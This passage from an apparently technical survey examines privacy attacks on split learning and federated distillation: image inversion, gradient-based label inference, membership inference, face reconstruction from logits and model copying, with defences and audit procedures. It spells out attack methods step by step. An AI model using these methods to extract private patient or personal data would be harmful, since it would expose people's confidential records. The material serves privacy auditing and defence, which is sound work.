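*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses a latent diffusion model, the type of generator behind many text-to-image systems. The attack repeatedly adjusts a generated image until its embedding approaches the observed one. It recovered images from deep layers of vision foundation models (large pretrained networks that many applications share) much better than earlier attacks did. This weakens the case for relying on a late cut.

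Both DRAG and the generator-based attack in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) were designed for split inference, where the client's layers no longer change. In split learning, a server would first need a good stand-in for the client's layers to compute the embeddings of its candidate images. It doesn't need a stand-in if the client's front layers come unchanged from a public model, because it can download them too.

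*Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* presents a new way to build the stand-in when parties hold different facts about the same people. The server works out which embeddings lie close together and trains a stand-in whose embeddings keep the same neighbours. The attack works even against defences that perturb the embeddings, but the server must be able to query the system, which is more likely in a running prediction service than during training.

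Generators also make reconstructions harder to score, because a generator trained on skin slides could produce a sharp, convincing slide that belongs to no patient. A realistic image is therefore poor evidence of a leak, and an auditor has to compare it with the actual private image.

### Auditing a cut layer

The clients' auditor has an advantage over the server, because the auditor can use the client's real layers. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) tests each embedding with two attackers. One is a defender with full access to the client's layers, and the other is a server with auxiliary data. Split learning clients could adapt this for each cut they are considering:

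1. Collect auxiliary images that the server could plausibly have. For the three hospitals, these should include slides from other hospitals. Keep the private images out of this set.
2. Train the network normally with the chosen cut, and save the embeddings and the server's layers throughout.
3. Run the auxiliary images through the client's real layers and train a decoder on the resulting pairs.
4. Run SDAR and FORA using only what the server would have. Repeat with different random starts and different amounts of auxiliary data.
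5. Apply all the decoders to the private embeddings and compare the results with the private images.

Reconstruction error is hard to interpret on its own, so the auditor should also calculate it for a plain grey image, the average auxiliary image and a reconstruction from a different patient's embedding. If the correct patient's embedding does no better than a different patient's, the decoder is producing typical images rather than recovering that patient's image. The auditor should also score the diagnostically important region separately, inspect the worst cases, and ask clinicians whether they can match reconstructions to patients.

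If an attack in step 4 succeeds, the cut is unsafe without further protection. If only the decoder from step 3 succeeds, privacy depends on keeping the front layers secret from the server. That secrecy is unlikely to last when clients pass those layers to each other or send them to a second server for averaging.

If every attack fails, the auditor has learned only that these attacks failed with this data and this amount of effort. An auditor who tested ResNet-20 at level 7 with PCAT would have seen errors close to those from guessing a plain grey image, and might have approved the cut. SDAR, which appeared in the same year, recovers recognisable images from the same embeddings. A server can also store embeddings and attack them years later with better methods, and the client cannot take them back.

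Testing only embeddings from the first round of training could miss later leaks. SDAR improves as it sees more rounds, and Erdoğan and colleagues found trained networks slightly easier to invert than untrained ones. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), which proposes a protection for medical images, tested it only with decoders trained on first-round embeddings, and did not test attackers that adapt over several rounds.

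An operator can also measure leakage without relying on a particular attack. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) proposes a statistical measure of how much a message reveals about the input behind it. The measure can complement attacks, but the operator would still have to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

Finally, an embedding can reveal a sensitive fact without revealing the image. Training pushes the client's layers to keep whatever the server needs for the prediction, so in the skin-cancer example, an embedding could show whether the patient's cancer is likely to progress even if the server couldn't rebuild the slide from it.

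## Testing whether split learning reveals the labels

In many commercial uses of split learning, the labels are the private data an attacker would want. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes an online platform that shows a company's adverts. The platform knows what each user has viewed, but only the advertiser knows who bought the product, because purchases happen on the advertiser's site. To predict purchases together, the platform acts as the client and the advertiser, which holds the labels, acts as the server.

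The likely attacker is an honest-but-curious client that studies the gradients it gets back. The two parties match their records before training, so the client knows which user each gradient belongs to. In U-shaped split learning, the attacker is instead the server. Using the SDAR attack, a server correctly guessed about 98 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels in this setting.

### How the gradient depends on the label

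With two classes, a network needs only one logit, ℓ. The predicted probability of a purchase is p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), and the label y is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else. The loss is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to ℓ is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

∂L/∂ℓ = p − y

By the chain rule, the gradient that the server returns for an embedding z is

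g = (p − y) · ∂ℓ/∂z

The first factor is negative for every buyer and positive for everyone else. The second factor measures how the logit responds to the embedding and does not depend on the label.

The toy skin-cancer classifier fits this formula if ℓ is the difference between its two logits, so ∂ℓ/∂z is (1, −2). For the patient with the embedding (3, 1), p is 0.73. The server returns (−0.27, 0.54) if the cancer progressed and (0.73, −1.46) if it did not.

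### The norm and direction attacks

Suppose 1,000 users see an advert, 100 of them are interested, and 30 of those buy. Even a very good model can't tell which of the interested users will buy, so it gives each of them a probability of 0.3. It gives the others a probability near zero, say 0.01. With the toy classifier's later layers, the gradients would be:

| User | Number of users | p − y | Gradient | Length |
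|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested, bought | 30 | −0.7 | (−0.7, 1.4) | 1.57 |
| Interested, did not buy | 70 | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.6) | 0.67 |
| Not interested | 900 | 0.01 | (0.01, −0.02) | 0.02 |

The norm attack ranks users by the length of their gradients, which puts all 30 buyers at the top. It works because the model rarely assigns anyone a high probability of buying, so its errors are largest for the people who buy. If most of the interested users bought, the interested non-buyers would have the longest gradients and the attack would make some mistakes.

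The direction attack uses the sign of p − y, which makes the gradients of buyers and non-buyers point in opposite directions. In a real network ∂ℓ/∂z varies from user to user, but Li and colleagues found that these vectors always lay within 90 degrees of each other. Two users' gradients are therefore less than 90 degrees apart if their labels match, and more than 90 degrees apart if they don't. To recover the labels, the client only needs to know which one is rarer, because users with that label have gradients that point away from most of the others.

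Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to activation functions that never decrease. But ∂ℓ/∂z also depends on the server's weights, which can be negative, like the −2 in the toy example. Other networks may therefore not follow the pattern that Li and colleagues observed in theirs.

They tested both attacks on two advertising datasets, Criteo and Avazu, and on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs. Fewer than 2 per cent of the ISIC lesions were positive, so they discarded most of the negatives to raise that share to 10 per cent. They measured leakage by the attacker's AUROC, which they call the leak AUC. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the labels leak completely. For the direction attack, they gave the attacker the gradient of one known positive example.

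Without protection, both attacks scored about 1 throughout training on ISIC, and the advertising results were similar. Gradients at the client's first layer also revealed the labels, even after backpropagation through several of the client's layers.

### Noise that hides the difference

The server can add random noise to each gradient before returning it. If the noise averages zero, the client's updates are still right on average. Equal noise in every direction protects the labels poorly. The ISIC gradients had 1,600 numbers each, and the two classes differed mainly along a single line, so little of the noise hid that difference. Even when the noise's squared length was more than 20 times that of the longest gradient in the batch, the direction attack still scored above 0.9.

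Li and colleagues designed Marvell to put more of the noise where it matters. It adds extra noise along the line that joins the two classes' average gradients, and it gives the two classes different amounts. For each batch, it chooses the noise that minimises

KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) + KL(P₀ ‖ P₁)

where P₁ and P₀ are the distributions of the noisy gradients for positive and negative examples. The operator sets a limit on the total noise. If the sum is at most k, and k is below 4, no attack that scores one gradient at a time can have a leak AUC above

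1/2 + √k/2 − k/8

With k = 0.04, the limit is 0.595. Marvell calculates the noise by assuming each class's gradients follow a normal distribution. This is only approximately true, so the real limit may be higher.

At a strong setting, both attacks fell to about 0.5 on ISIC. Such a setting slows training and may make the model less accurate, although Marvell almost always leaked less than equal noise did at the same accuracy. Finding a good setting also takes a long time. Li and colleagues made more than 20 training runs per dataset to map the trade-off, and each run took about 12 hours on ISIC and 37 on Criteo.

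Li and colleagues also tested a simpler method, max_norm, which has no setting to tune. It adds random noise that stretches, shrinks or flips each gradient along its own line, so that the gradient's expected squared length equals that of the longest gradient in the batch. Max_norm sometimes did better than Marvell against these two attacks. However, the longest gradient in each batch gets no noise, and Li and colleagues warn that a new attack might defeat the method.

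A client might also defeat Marvell by averaging the gradients it receives for the same user over many epochs. Marvell adds new noise each time, and averaging could cancel much of it. The true gradients change during training, which makes this harder. Li and colleagues left open whether old gradients would help an attacker.

### Grouping gradients and embeddings

The norm and direction attacks work only with two classes. *LEA* (2026) tries to remove this limit with an attack that enumerates possible labels. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) had already handled more classes by sorting gradients into groups.

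Examples of the same class produce similar gradients, which is easiest to see early in training, when the model makes nearly the same prediction for every example. If it gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3, the gradient at the logits is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) for an example of the first class, (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) for the second and (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) for the third. The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 if their examples share a class and −0.5 if they don't. Liu and Lyu grouped the gradients with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of several centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. An attacker with one labelled example per class can then match each group to its class.

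The attacker can be a client without labels or the server in U-shaped split learning. After training there are no more gradients, so the attacker groups embeddings instead. This also works for people who were not in the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Joint model, new examples | Gradients, cut near the output | Gradients, cut after the first layer | Embeddings of new examples, cut near the output |
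|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98 | 100 | 99.9 | 88.9 |
| Clothing | 90 | 100 | 99.5 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79 | 100 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 100 | 22.1 | 26.0 |
| Dogs and cats | 88 | 100 | 99.0 | 87.6 |
| Cancer tissue | 81 | 100 | 96.4 | 85.0 |

The gradient attack can recover labels more accurately than the joint model predicts them because the server computes gradients from the true labels, whereas an embedding of a new example contains only what the model can extract from the input.

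Liu and Lyu also had the label holder train with DP-SGD, the usual way to train a network with differential privacy. The attack failed only at noise levels that also ruined the model. One reason may be that DP-SGD normally adds noise to a network's weight updates, which would leave the returned gradients unprotected. Setting the smallest 90 per cent of the gradient values to zero didn't stop the attack either.

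These results may not carry over to other networks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, also grouped gradients and got very low accuracy, sometimes worse than guessing, even on handwritten digits. They don't explain why their scores conflict with the earlier ones. A failed grouping attack doesn't show that the gradients are safe, since each gradient is still computed using the label.

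In another attack, *ExPLoit* (2021), the client trains a substitute for the server's layers together with a set of guessed labels, until the two reproduce the gradients it received. According to Liu and Lyu, this recovered 97.0 to 99.9 per cent of labels when the network was split two or three layers from the end, but the attacker had to know the proportion of each label. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* (2021) recovered labels with high accuracy from gradients averaged over a batch, even though the system encrypted the messages.

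### Completing the client's own layers

Training teaches the client's layers to extract whatever predicts the label, and the client keeps those layers afterwards. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, had a client turn them into a complete classifier:

1. The client takes part in training normally.
2. It adds new final layers, with random weights, to its own.
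3. It trains the result on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, for which the model supplies its own provisional labels.

A company could get the few labels it needs by paying its own employees for theirs, as Fu and colleagues point out.

On CIFAR-10, with each party holding half of every image, a client with 40 labels correctly labelled 80.2 per cent of the training images and 63.0 per cent of new ones. The joint model scored 82.8 per cent on new images. When the client started from random weights instead of its trained layers, it correctly labelled only 17.0 per cent of the training images, so most of its success seems to come from the joint training. But Fu and colleagues left out the random flipping and cropping that their training method normally includes, which probably weakened this baseline.

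A malicious client can infer the labels slightly better by enlarging the updates to its own layers whenever they keep pointing the same way. These layers then learn faster, and the server's part of the model comes to rely on them. This raised the score on CIFAR-10's training images to 84.8 per cent. The joint model's accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.4 per cent, a drop that the server's operator could easily miss. None of the four defences that Fu and colleagues tried, including noisy and compressed gradients, was effective against either version of the attack.

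The attack is weaker when the client holds fewer of the features. With an eighth of the features in Criteo, the honest-but-curious client could infer hardly any labels, while the malicious one was right about 60 per cent of the time.

### Labels that don't match appearances, and earlier cuts

Liu and colleagues argue that two attacks, completing the client's layers and grouping its embeddings, work mainly when the labels match natural groups in the data. To test this, they gave the same images new labels. On handwritten digits, the completion attack's score fell from 93.9 per cent when the labels were the digits themselves to 18.7 per cent when the labels were odd or even.

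However, most of this fall comes from how the score was calculated. The score is the attacker's accuracy divided by the accuracy of guessing, then multiplied by 10 per cent, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. A perfect attack on a two-class task therefore scores only 20 per cent. Reversing the calculation shows that the attacker told odd digits from even ones with 93.3 per cent accuracy. The argument is better supported for grouping embeddings, which did slightly worse than guessing on two of the three relabelled versions of the house numbers. The completion attack beat guessing on all five datasets.

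Their second finding, which doesn't depend on this calculation, is that cutting the network earlier can make the attacks less accurate. They moved the cut three layers closer to the input and left the rest of the network unchanged. On house numbers, the completion attack's accuracy fell from 83.9 to 64.5 per cent, and the embedding-grouping attack's fell from 73.0 to 20.5 per cent. On handwritten digits, the completion attack's accuracy fell only from 96.5 to 93.9 per cent. The joint model's accuracy barely changed in these tests, and an earlier cut also made five other defences more effective.

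Later layers make the label easier to extract, which explains this better than Liu and colleagues' claim that later layers contain more information about the label. A layer can't add information that its input lacked. An attacker with more labelled examples might therefore recover more labels from an early cut than these tests suggest. An early cut is also a poor defence against gradient attacks, since Liu and Lyu still recovered most labels on five of their six datasets with the cut after the first layer.

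The advertiser wants the model cut early to protect its labels, while the platform wants it cut late to protect its users' data.

### Randomising the labels

Li and colleagues considered differential privacy unsuitable for the returned gradients, because it usually hides whether an example took part in training and the client already knows that. The server can instead apply it to the labels. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey, describe a method called randomised response, in which the server flips some labels at random before training. With two classes, it keeps each true label with probability

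e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is 73 per cent when ε is 1 and 95 per cent when ε is 3. If the server flips the labels once and reuses them every epoch, the client can't average the noise away. Even an attack that recovers every training label gets only the randomised ones.

Flipping labels at random can make training much harder when one label is rare. In the advertising example with ε = 1, about 22 of the 30 buyers keep their label, but about 261 of the 970 other users are also labelled as buyers. A user labelled as a buyer has only an 8 per cent chance of having bought anything. This protects the real buyers well, but the model has to learn from buyer labels that are mostly wrong.

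Randomising also doesn't stop the client from guessing labels well. The survey cites work showing that label inference can remain feasible even under a strong privacy guarantee for labels. If the model still learns which kinds of users tend to buy, the client can use that pattern to predict an individual's label without seeing it.

Another approach is to train on made-up labels that only the server can translate back. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* proposed doing this with a confusional autoencoder, a network that replaces each label with a mixture of several classes. *Training on Fake Labels* (2024) also uses transformed labels.

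### Auditing the labels

The server can test for leaks because it has the true labels and a record of every gradient it returned. Li and colleagues calculated the leak AUC for every batch and reported the 95th percentile, because an average could hide a short period of heavy leakage. To test attacks on trained layers, the auditor needs the client's cooperation and a baseline. The baseline should be the best classifier the client could build from its own features and the same few labels without joint training. If that classifier already predicts most purchases, a high attack score is weak evidence that split learning revealed the labels.

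## Testing what shared logits reveal about private data

Private data affects a client's logits for public examples only through the trained model, but researchers have still used these logits to estimate a client's mix of labels, identify examples it trained on, produce likenesses of people in its data and copy its model. A server running these attacks relies on seeing each client's logits separately, so secure aggregation would block or weaken them in designs that allow it.

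### The mix of labels

A classifier trained mostly on one class tends to give that class too high a probability. Shi and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 images with too many cats and trucks, then ran it on 500 new images of each class. For the horses, its average probabilities were 57 per cent for horse, 22 per cent for cat and 7 per cent for truck.

A server can use this to estimate a client's mix of labels. It chooses public examples spread evenly across the classes and averages the client's probabilities for them:

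p̂ = (1/n) Σ softmax(z(x))

Here n is the number of public examples, z(x) is the client's logits for example x, and p̂ is the estimated share of each class in the client's data. Averaging the estimates from several rounds gives a steadier estimate.

For example, suppose 20 per cent of a hospital's tumours progressed, compared with half of those in the public slides. A model trained on an even mix gives "progresses" a probability of 80 per cent on the slides where the cancer progressed and 20 per cent on the others. Because the hospital had four tumours that did not progress for each one that did, an ideal model trained on its data would divide the odds by four. Odds of 4 to 1 would become 1 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 would become 1 to 16.

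| Public slides | Model trained on an even mix | Model trained at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer progressed | 80% | 50% |
| Cancer did not progress | 20% | 6% |
| Average | 50% | 28% |

The server's estimate is 28 per cent, which is too high but clearly below half. If the slides were easier to classify and the evenly trained model gave 99 and 1 per cent, the hospital's model would average 48 per cent and reveal very little. The attack therefore works best on models that often give intermediate probabilities.

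Shi and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients and averaged the estimates over ten rounds. These are the results for DS-FL on CIFAR-10. The KL divergence measures how far the estimated mix is from the true one, and the largest error is for the worst-estimated class, in percentage points:

| Mix of classes | KL divergence, attack | KL divergence, random guess | Largest error, attack | Largest error, random guess |
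|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even (α = 10) | 0.01 | 0.42 | 3 | 13 |
| Uneven (α = 1) | 0.10 | 0.66 | 11 | 20 |
| Very uneven (α = 0.1) | 0.11 | 1.93 | 16 | 57 |

A random guess is a weak baseline. Assuming equal shares of all ten classes would give a KL divergence of roughly 0.05 for the nearly even mix and 0.5 for the uneven one, judging by how the experiment divided the data. The attack still does about five times better than this equal-shares guess. Even where it got the proportions wrong, it usually ranked the classes in the right order.

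FedMD leaked somewhat less, with a KL divergence of 0.17 for the uneven mix. Shi and colleagues think this is because its clients train on labelled public data first, which reduces overfitting to the private data. FedMD's models were also more accurate, which would have the same effect as the easier slides in the example. The difference nearly disappeared when the public images came from CIFAR-100, with a KL divergence of 0.11 for FedMD and 0.10 for DS-FL. None of those images belongs to a CIFAR-10 class, so the attack doesn't need a public dataset perfectly balanced across the client's own classes.

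Using more public images makes the estimate slightly better. With 10,000 images per round instead of 5,000, the KL divergence for DS-FL fell from 0.10 to 0.07. Sending only the top class for each example, instead of a probability for every class, gives the server less information. *Selective Knowledge Sharing for Privacy-Preserving Federated Distillation without A Good Teacher* (2023) found that this reduced leakage in image-reconstruction tests, but warned that attackers could still infer a client's label distribution.

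The attack reveals facts about a whole dataset, not about individuals. It might show the server that progression was more common among Munich's patients than Cologne's. A hospital might not mind that, but a drug company might mind a great deal if the proportions showed what kind of compound it had been testing.

### Whether an example was in the training data

Membership inference needs more than a confident prediction, because an easy example gets one from almost any model. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), introduced by Nicholas Carlini and others, allows for this by comparing the client's model with reference models that did not train on the example. The attacker needs the example itself and its label. It takes the probability p that each model gives the correct label and converts it to log-odds:

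φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

It then fits a normal distribution to the reference models' scores and calculates λ, the share of that distribution below the client's score. A λ close to 1 suggests that the client trained on the example.

Suppose Munich's model gives the correct label for a slide a probability of 95 per cent, so φ is 2.94. If the reference models average 0.6, or about 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8, Munich's score is 2.9 standard deviations above the average and λ is 0.998. On an easier slide, the reference models might average 2.5, or about 92 per cent, with the same standard deviation. Munich's score of 2.94 would then be only 0.6 standard deviations above the average, and λ would be 0.71.

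An attacker would normally train the reference models on data similar to the client's. A server in federated distillation may not have such data, and it may not know the client's mix of classes. Shi and colleagues found two substitutes:

- **Other clients' models.** The server first estimates every client's label mix, then uses the clients whose mix is close to the target's (a KL divergence below 0.1). This needs no extra training, but it fails if few clients have similar data, and any other client that also holds the example is a bad reference.
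- **Distilled copies.** The server trains copies of the target's model on its logits for public examples, leaving out the example in question. The copies learn how the model behaves in general but often don't pick up its extra confidence on examples it trained on. In the tests, the server made 32 copies for each client, each from a random 80 per cent of the public examples.

In the tests, the distilled copies had the same network design as the target's model, although the server isn't supposed to know that design. This may have made the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be in practice.

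The table shows the percentage of training examples that the attack identified (the true-positive rate) at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other examples. Random guessing would identify 1 per cent. Each client's data had a nearly even mix of classes.

| Dataset | DS-FL, other clients' models | DS-FL, distilled copies | Cronus, distilled copies | FedMD, distilled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
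| CIFAR-10 | 21.96% | 35.76% | 32.69% | 20.94% |
| CINIC-10 | 11.23% | 17.32% | 15.91% | 13.83% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 4.08% | 5.91% | 2.43% | 1.94% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 1.80% | 1.85% | 1.73% | 3.07% |

The highest rate, 35.76 per cent, is serious. If the server tested a client's 4,000 training images and 4,000 others, it would correctly identify about 1,430 training images and wrongly flag 40 of the others, so 97 per cent of its positive results would be right. But that share would fall to about one in four if only one in a hundred of the tested images were training images.

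On the clothing photographs, the attack barely beat guessing. This is probably because the clients' models generalise better on that dataset, so they are about as confident on new images as on their training images. A client training alone reached 78.8 per cent accuracy on clothing, but only 54.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. An operator therefore can't assume that the attack's success rate on one dataset will hold for another.

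Uneven data also makes the attack harder. In DS-FL on CIFAR-10, the rate with distilled copies fell from 35.76 to 12.89 per cent when clients had very uneven label mixes. A model trained mostly on cats is very confident about all cats, including those outside its training data. Such clients are not safer overall, because their unusual label mix is then the more revealing fact.

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between DS-FL and Cronus to Cronus sending probabilities while their version of DS-FL sends logits, which are better for training copies. But Itahara and colleagues designed DS-FL to send probabilities too, so a faithful implementation might leak less than this test suggests.

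These rates come from the first round, after the clients had trained for 20 epochs on their private data. With distilled copies, the attack weakened over later rounds and then levelled off, because learning from the consensus reduces overfitting. This decline doesn't help a client much if the server kept the first-round logits. Training for less time between messages also weakens the attack. In a separate DS-FL test, the true-positive rate was 8.10 per cent with two local epochs and 15.43 per cent with six. However, less local training leaves the clients with less to teach each other.

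An average score can hide this kind of leak. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shao and colleagues, the attacker was right 51.75 per cent of the time against FedMD, little better than guessing. But an attacker could identify one member in 25 with certainty, guess about everyone else, and still be right only 51 per cent of the time.

### Adding target examples to the public dataset

Shi and colleagues have the server add an example to the public dataset to get the client's score for it. They still call the server honest-but-curious because the protocols let it choose which public examples to use in each round.

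This stretches the term, because clients also train on the public examples, and a server that adds its own changes what they train on. If the clients agreed on a fixed public dataset beforehand, adding to it would clearly break the protocol, and operators should treat it as an attack by a malicious server. The label-mix attack avoids this problem because it uses ordinary public examples.

A client could check the public dataset against its own records and refuse to send logits for any matches. Shi and colleagues tried two ways around this. In one, the server trains a copy of the client's model on the logits it receives and runs the copy on the withheld example. In the other, the server adds noise to the example and asks for logits on the altered versions. On CIFAR-10, with other clients' models as references, the attacks had true-positive rates of 4.53 and 4.23 per cent, down from about 22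 per cent but still above the 1 per cent expected from guessing.

If a client withholds logits only for examples in its training data, the server can identify those examples from the gaps in the client's reply. It would be safer for all clients to remove the matching examples from the public dataset before training starts, through a process that hides who requested each removal.

### Membership attacks by other clients

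Clients usually receive only the consensus, which makes it harder for them to attack each other. If one of ten clients has a logit that is 2 points higher because it trained on an example, the average rises by only 0.2. Averaging hides less in a smaller group. With two clients and a plain average, each can double the average and subtract its own logits to recover the other's exactly. With three, Bonn could recover the sum of Cologne's and Munich's logits.

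Shi and colleagues describe two earlier attacks by clients. In FD-Leaks, a malicious client uses its own model to learn how predictions on training examples differ from predictions on other examples, and looks for the same difference in other clients' predictions. FD-Leaks reached up to 75 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 50 per cent. MIA-FedDL reached 67.0 per cent, but needs extra data that resembles the target's data.

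*GradDiff* (Wang, Wu and Guan, 2024) describes an attack that either a client or the server can use to infer membership by comparing gradients. Shi and colleagues report that it was right 67.06 and 79.07 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 against two other distillation designs, and that it also needs data resembling the private data. *GradDiff* also proposes a stronger version in which the attacker alters the target's model. All these figures are average accuracies from different experiments, so they don't show which attack would identify the most people with few mistakes.

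### Likenesses of people in the private data

Takahashi and colleagues tested whether a server could recover private images from logits on completely different images. They used face recognition, where each class is one person. The server already had some non-sensitive pictures of the people it was targeting. In one dataset, the targets wore masks in the public photographs but not in the private ones.

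The attack, called Paired-Logits Inversion, uses the difference in confidence between two models. The client has trained on a person's private photographs and should recognise them easily. A server model trained only on public data should be less sure. The attack works as follows:

1. The server trains its own model on the public data.
2. For public photographs of people who are not targets, it collects the client's predictions and its own model's predictions.
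3. It trains an inversion network to turn each pair of predictions back into the photograph.
4. It works out what pair of predictions a private photograph of the target would probably produce.
5. It feeds that pair to the inversion network, which produces a portrait.

For step 4, the server finds the predictions that maximise

c_j + s_j + a·H(s)

where c_j and s_j are the probabilities that the client's and server's models give to target person j. H(s) is the entropy of the server's prediction, which is high when the model is unsure, and a sets its weight. The best value of c_j is 1. With J people, the best value of s_j is

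e^(1/a) / (J − 1 + e^(1/a))

and every other person gets 1 / (J − 1 + e^(1/a)). In the tests, a was 5. With 1,000 people, the server's model gives the target 0.122 per cent and everyone else 0.100 per cent. In effect, the inversion network has to produce a face that the client's model recognises with certainty and the server's model hardly recognises at all.

With several clients, the server trains an inversion network for each and gets several portraits of the target. It picks one that looks unlike the others and has little noise, because the portrait from the client with the target's private photographs tends to be more distinctive. This choice may therefore also reveal which client holds them.

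The table gives the percentage of targets for whom the attack succeeded. An attack succeeded if the portrait was closer to the average of the target's private photographs than to any other average.

| Dataset | Public photographs of the targets | FedMD, one client | FedMD, ten clients | DS-FL, ten clients | FedGEMS, ten clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Wearing masks | 99.5% | 79.0% | 15.5% | 71.5% |
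| LAG | Taken when they were younger | 60.0% | 63.5% | 15.0% | 26.5% |
| FaceScrub | Blurred | 94.0% | 74.5% | 62.5% | 20.0% |

An earlier inversion attack that didn't use paired predictions succeeded on only 10 per cent of the masked faces under FedMD with ten clients. But the confidence gap explains only part of the improvement. When Takahashi and colleagues used only the client's logits, with no initial guess at the faces, their attack succeeded on 71.5 per cent of the LFW targets, compared with 76.5 per cent when they added the server's predictions.

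It is also unclear how much of each portrait came from the logits. Before receiving any logits, the server can use an image generator to remove the mask from a public photograph and use the result as an initial guess. On LFW, these guesses had a structural similarity of 0.923 to the private images, where 1 means identical, while the attack's final portraits scored 0.476 at the settings in the table. The initial guesses also scored higher than the final portraits on the other two datasets.

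The logits did add some details. The attack sometimes recovered a beard hidden under a mask, which the generator had no information about. The results without initial guesses also show that the attack doesn't depend entirely on those guesses. A useful control would be to attack a client that trained on the same public data but had no private photographs of the target. If the portraits were equally good, the attack would not be recovering the private photographs.

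An attack's success rate and the quality of its images can also move in opposite directions. Under FedMD with ten clients, raising the softmax temperature from 0.3 to 3 increased the success rate on LFW from 4.5 to 79.0 per cent, but reduced the similarity to the private images from 0.745 to 0.476. The portraits produced at 0.3 were clearer, but they looked more like generic faces and less like the right person.

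Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack produces a typical image of each class, not an exact private photograph. This is a serious leak in face recognition because each class is a person. In the skin-cancer classifier, each class contains many patients, so a typical slide from the "progresses" class might reveal nothing about any of them. The tests also used images only 64 pixels wide and a very small network.

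Attackers without pictures of the targets seem to do worse. On CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues trained an image generator using a client's outputs under FedMD. The generated images had a Fréchet inception distance of 362 from real images, compared with 238 when the attacker had the client's weights under federated averaging. A lower distance means a closer match.

### A copy of the client's model

A client may care more about keeping its model private than about any single record. For example, a drug company may have spent years building a model that predicts which compounds are toxic. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, tested whether a server could copy a client's model using only the logits it receives during normal training. Their attack, AdaMSA, does not require the server to know the model's design,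 have data similar to the client's, or choose the public examples.

The server trains its copy to match an average of the client's recent logits for each public example. At round T, the target is

p̂ = Σ (t/Z) · p_t

where p_t is the client's logits from round t, the sum runs from round T − T₀ to round T, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. With T₀ = 3, the target for round 30 combines rounds 27 to 30 with weights of 24, 25, 25 and 26 per cent, so it is almost a plain average.

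Averaging helps because each round's model makes slightly different mistakes. In a test on house numbers, the copy was 68.99 per cent accurate when it learned only from the current round's logits. Adding logits from three earlier rounds raised its accuracy to 71.25 per cent, compared with 71.11 per cent for the client's own model. Adding a fourth earlier round made almost no difference.

The copy's usefulness depends strongly on the public data. For the result above, the public images were also house numbers. When Wan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images instead, the copy scored 53.78 per cent and the client's model 53.57. The copy still matched the client's model, but both scores were much lower because unrelated public images made it harder for the clients to learn from each other.

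Wan and colleagues also derived a bound that depends on the public data. If a share m of the public examples comes from the same source as the private data, then

|e_public − e_private| ≤ (1 − m)(d/2 + λ)

where the left side is the difference between a model's error rates on public and private data. On the right, d measures how different the two sources are, and λ is the lowest combined error that one model could have on both. When m is 1, the difference is zero. The formula explains why a copy trained on similar public data should also work on private data, but it doesn't show how accurate that copy will be.

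The paper is also inconsistent about the model behind its main result. The text describes the client's model in this test as having two convolutional layers, but a later table gives the same scores for a model with three. In that table, the copy of the two-layer model scored 69.33 per cent, compared with 71.11 for the original. The overall finding still holds, but a copy may score slightly lower than the original.

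The bigger problem is that similar accuracy doesn't prove the server copied anything specific to the client. Two models that each classify 71 per cent of images correctly could give the same answer for as few as 42 per cent of the images. To show that one model copies the other, Wan and colleagues would need to measure how often the two agree, especially when the original is wrong.

Federated distillation also deliberately shares much of this knowledge with everyone through the consensus logits. A server could train a reasonably accurate model on these without singling out any client. In the main tests by Wan and colleagues, all ten clients had data from the same distribution, so the consensus was probably very close to each client's own predictions. The tests lacked a baseline copy trained only on the consensus. If such a copy also reached about 71 per cent, the attack would have gained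 little beyond what the protocol already shares.

Wan and colleagues tested clients with different mixes of classes, and the copies were still about as accurate as the originals. At the most uneven setting, the client's model scored 63.99 per cent and the copy 64.02. But this test had no consensus baseline either, and it measured only accuracy. The attack matters most to a client whose model is much better than the others or has an unusual skill, because the client's own logits would retain strengths that the consensus would dilute.

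### Auditing shared logits

An audit of shared logits could proceed as follows:

1. **Record the messages.** Check whether clients send logits, probabilities or only the top class, and whether the server sees each client's message or just the total. If the server sees only the total, run the tests on that as well as on individual logits, in case some clients share theirs with the server.
2. **Fix the public dataset before training.** Look for exact and near matches with private records, and for pictures of the same people. Give every client a way to verify that the server has not added anything later.
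3. **Estimate each client's label mix.** Average its probabilities over the public examples in every round. Compare the errors with those from assuming equal shares, and with any figures the client has already published.
4. **Test membership.** Before training, randomly choose some private examples to leave out, so that the members and non-members come from the same source. In a test run, add both groups to the public dataset and use both kinds of reference model. Test every round, including the first, and report how many members the attack finds at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent or lower.
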